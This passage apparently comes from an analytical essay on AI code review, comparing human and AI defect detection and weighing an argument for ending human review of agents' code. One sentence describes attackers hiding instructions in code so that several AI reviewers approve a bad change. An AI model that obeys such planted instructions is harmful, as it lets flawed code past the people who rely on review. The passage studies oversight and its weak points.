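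For another set of programs, the researchers wrote reviews that listed every planted defect and told the developers that an AI had produced them. The developers usually kept the whole list, so people seem willing to accept good AI comments. A current model would probably raise their detection rate by finding more defects than GPT-4 did, but they may still add little of their own. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques also mostly kept or deleted its comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted theirs, which would preserve the independence assumed in calculating the 82.1%.

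### The case for ending human review

If people add so little, a team might do better to leave code review to agents. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review, including explaining changes to the rest of the team, and can consult the full code, its tests and its history at any hour. On this view, human review of agents' code only appears to make it safer, while the queue of unread changes grows. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally responsible.

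By Yang and colleagues' figures, the combined detection rate would fall from 82.1% to 50% without the AI reviewer, but only to 71.9% without the people. The ten percentage points that people add may not justify an hour of a developer's time on a routine change, but they probably do on a change that could expose customers' data. People were also better than the AI reviewers at finding maintainability defects.

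Monperrus accepts that an agent may overlook the kinds of defect it tends to write, and suggests requiring several different agents to approve a change before it is merged. In Zietsman's third experiment, that rule would have stopped four of the five bugs, one more than Claude stopped alone. It would not have stopped the wrong diagnosis codes, which every model missed. The rule also means that a false alarm from any one agent blocks a change. An attacker might hide instructions in the code that cause several agents to approve a bad change, and Monperrus describes such instructions as an unsolved problem.

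Ending human review would also remove a source of evidence about how well AI reviewers perform. Half of the bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues were identified from human reviewers' comments. Without such comments, developers would have to judge AI reviewers mainly by the defects that users report, which would leave out most of the defects that cause harm without users noticing.

Adding AI review while keeping human review doesn't seem to solve the shortage of time. In the Microsoft survey, Newman and colleagues compared four measures of how much respondents used or saw AI review with how hard they found it to keep up. None of the measures was associated with less difficulty, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more. Heavy workloads may have led them to use it, so the survey can't show that AI review made it harder to keep up. Most respondents thought it had improved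 the quality of their reviews (78%) and their speed (68%).

This could support Monperrus's argument, which implies that a required human step will remain the bottleneck. But the survey measured workload and opinions, not missed defects. Some of the saved time may go to checking AI comments, since 89% of the respondents asked about AI comments on the changes they reviewed had checked whether those comments were valid or relevant.
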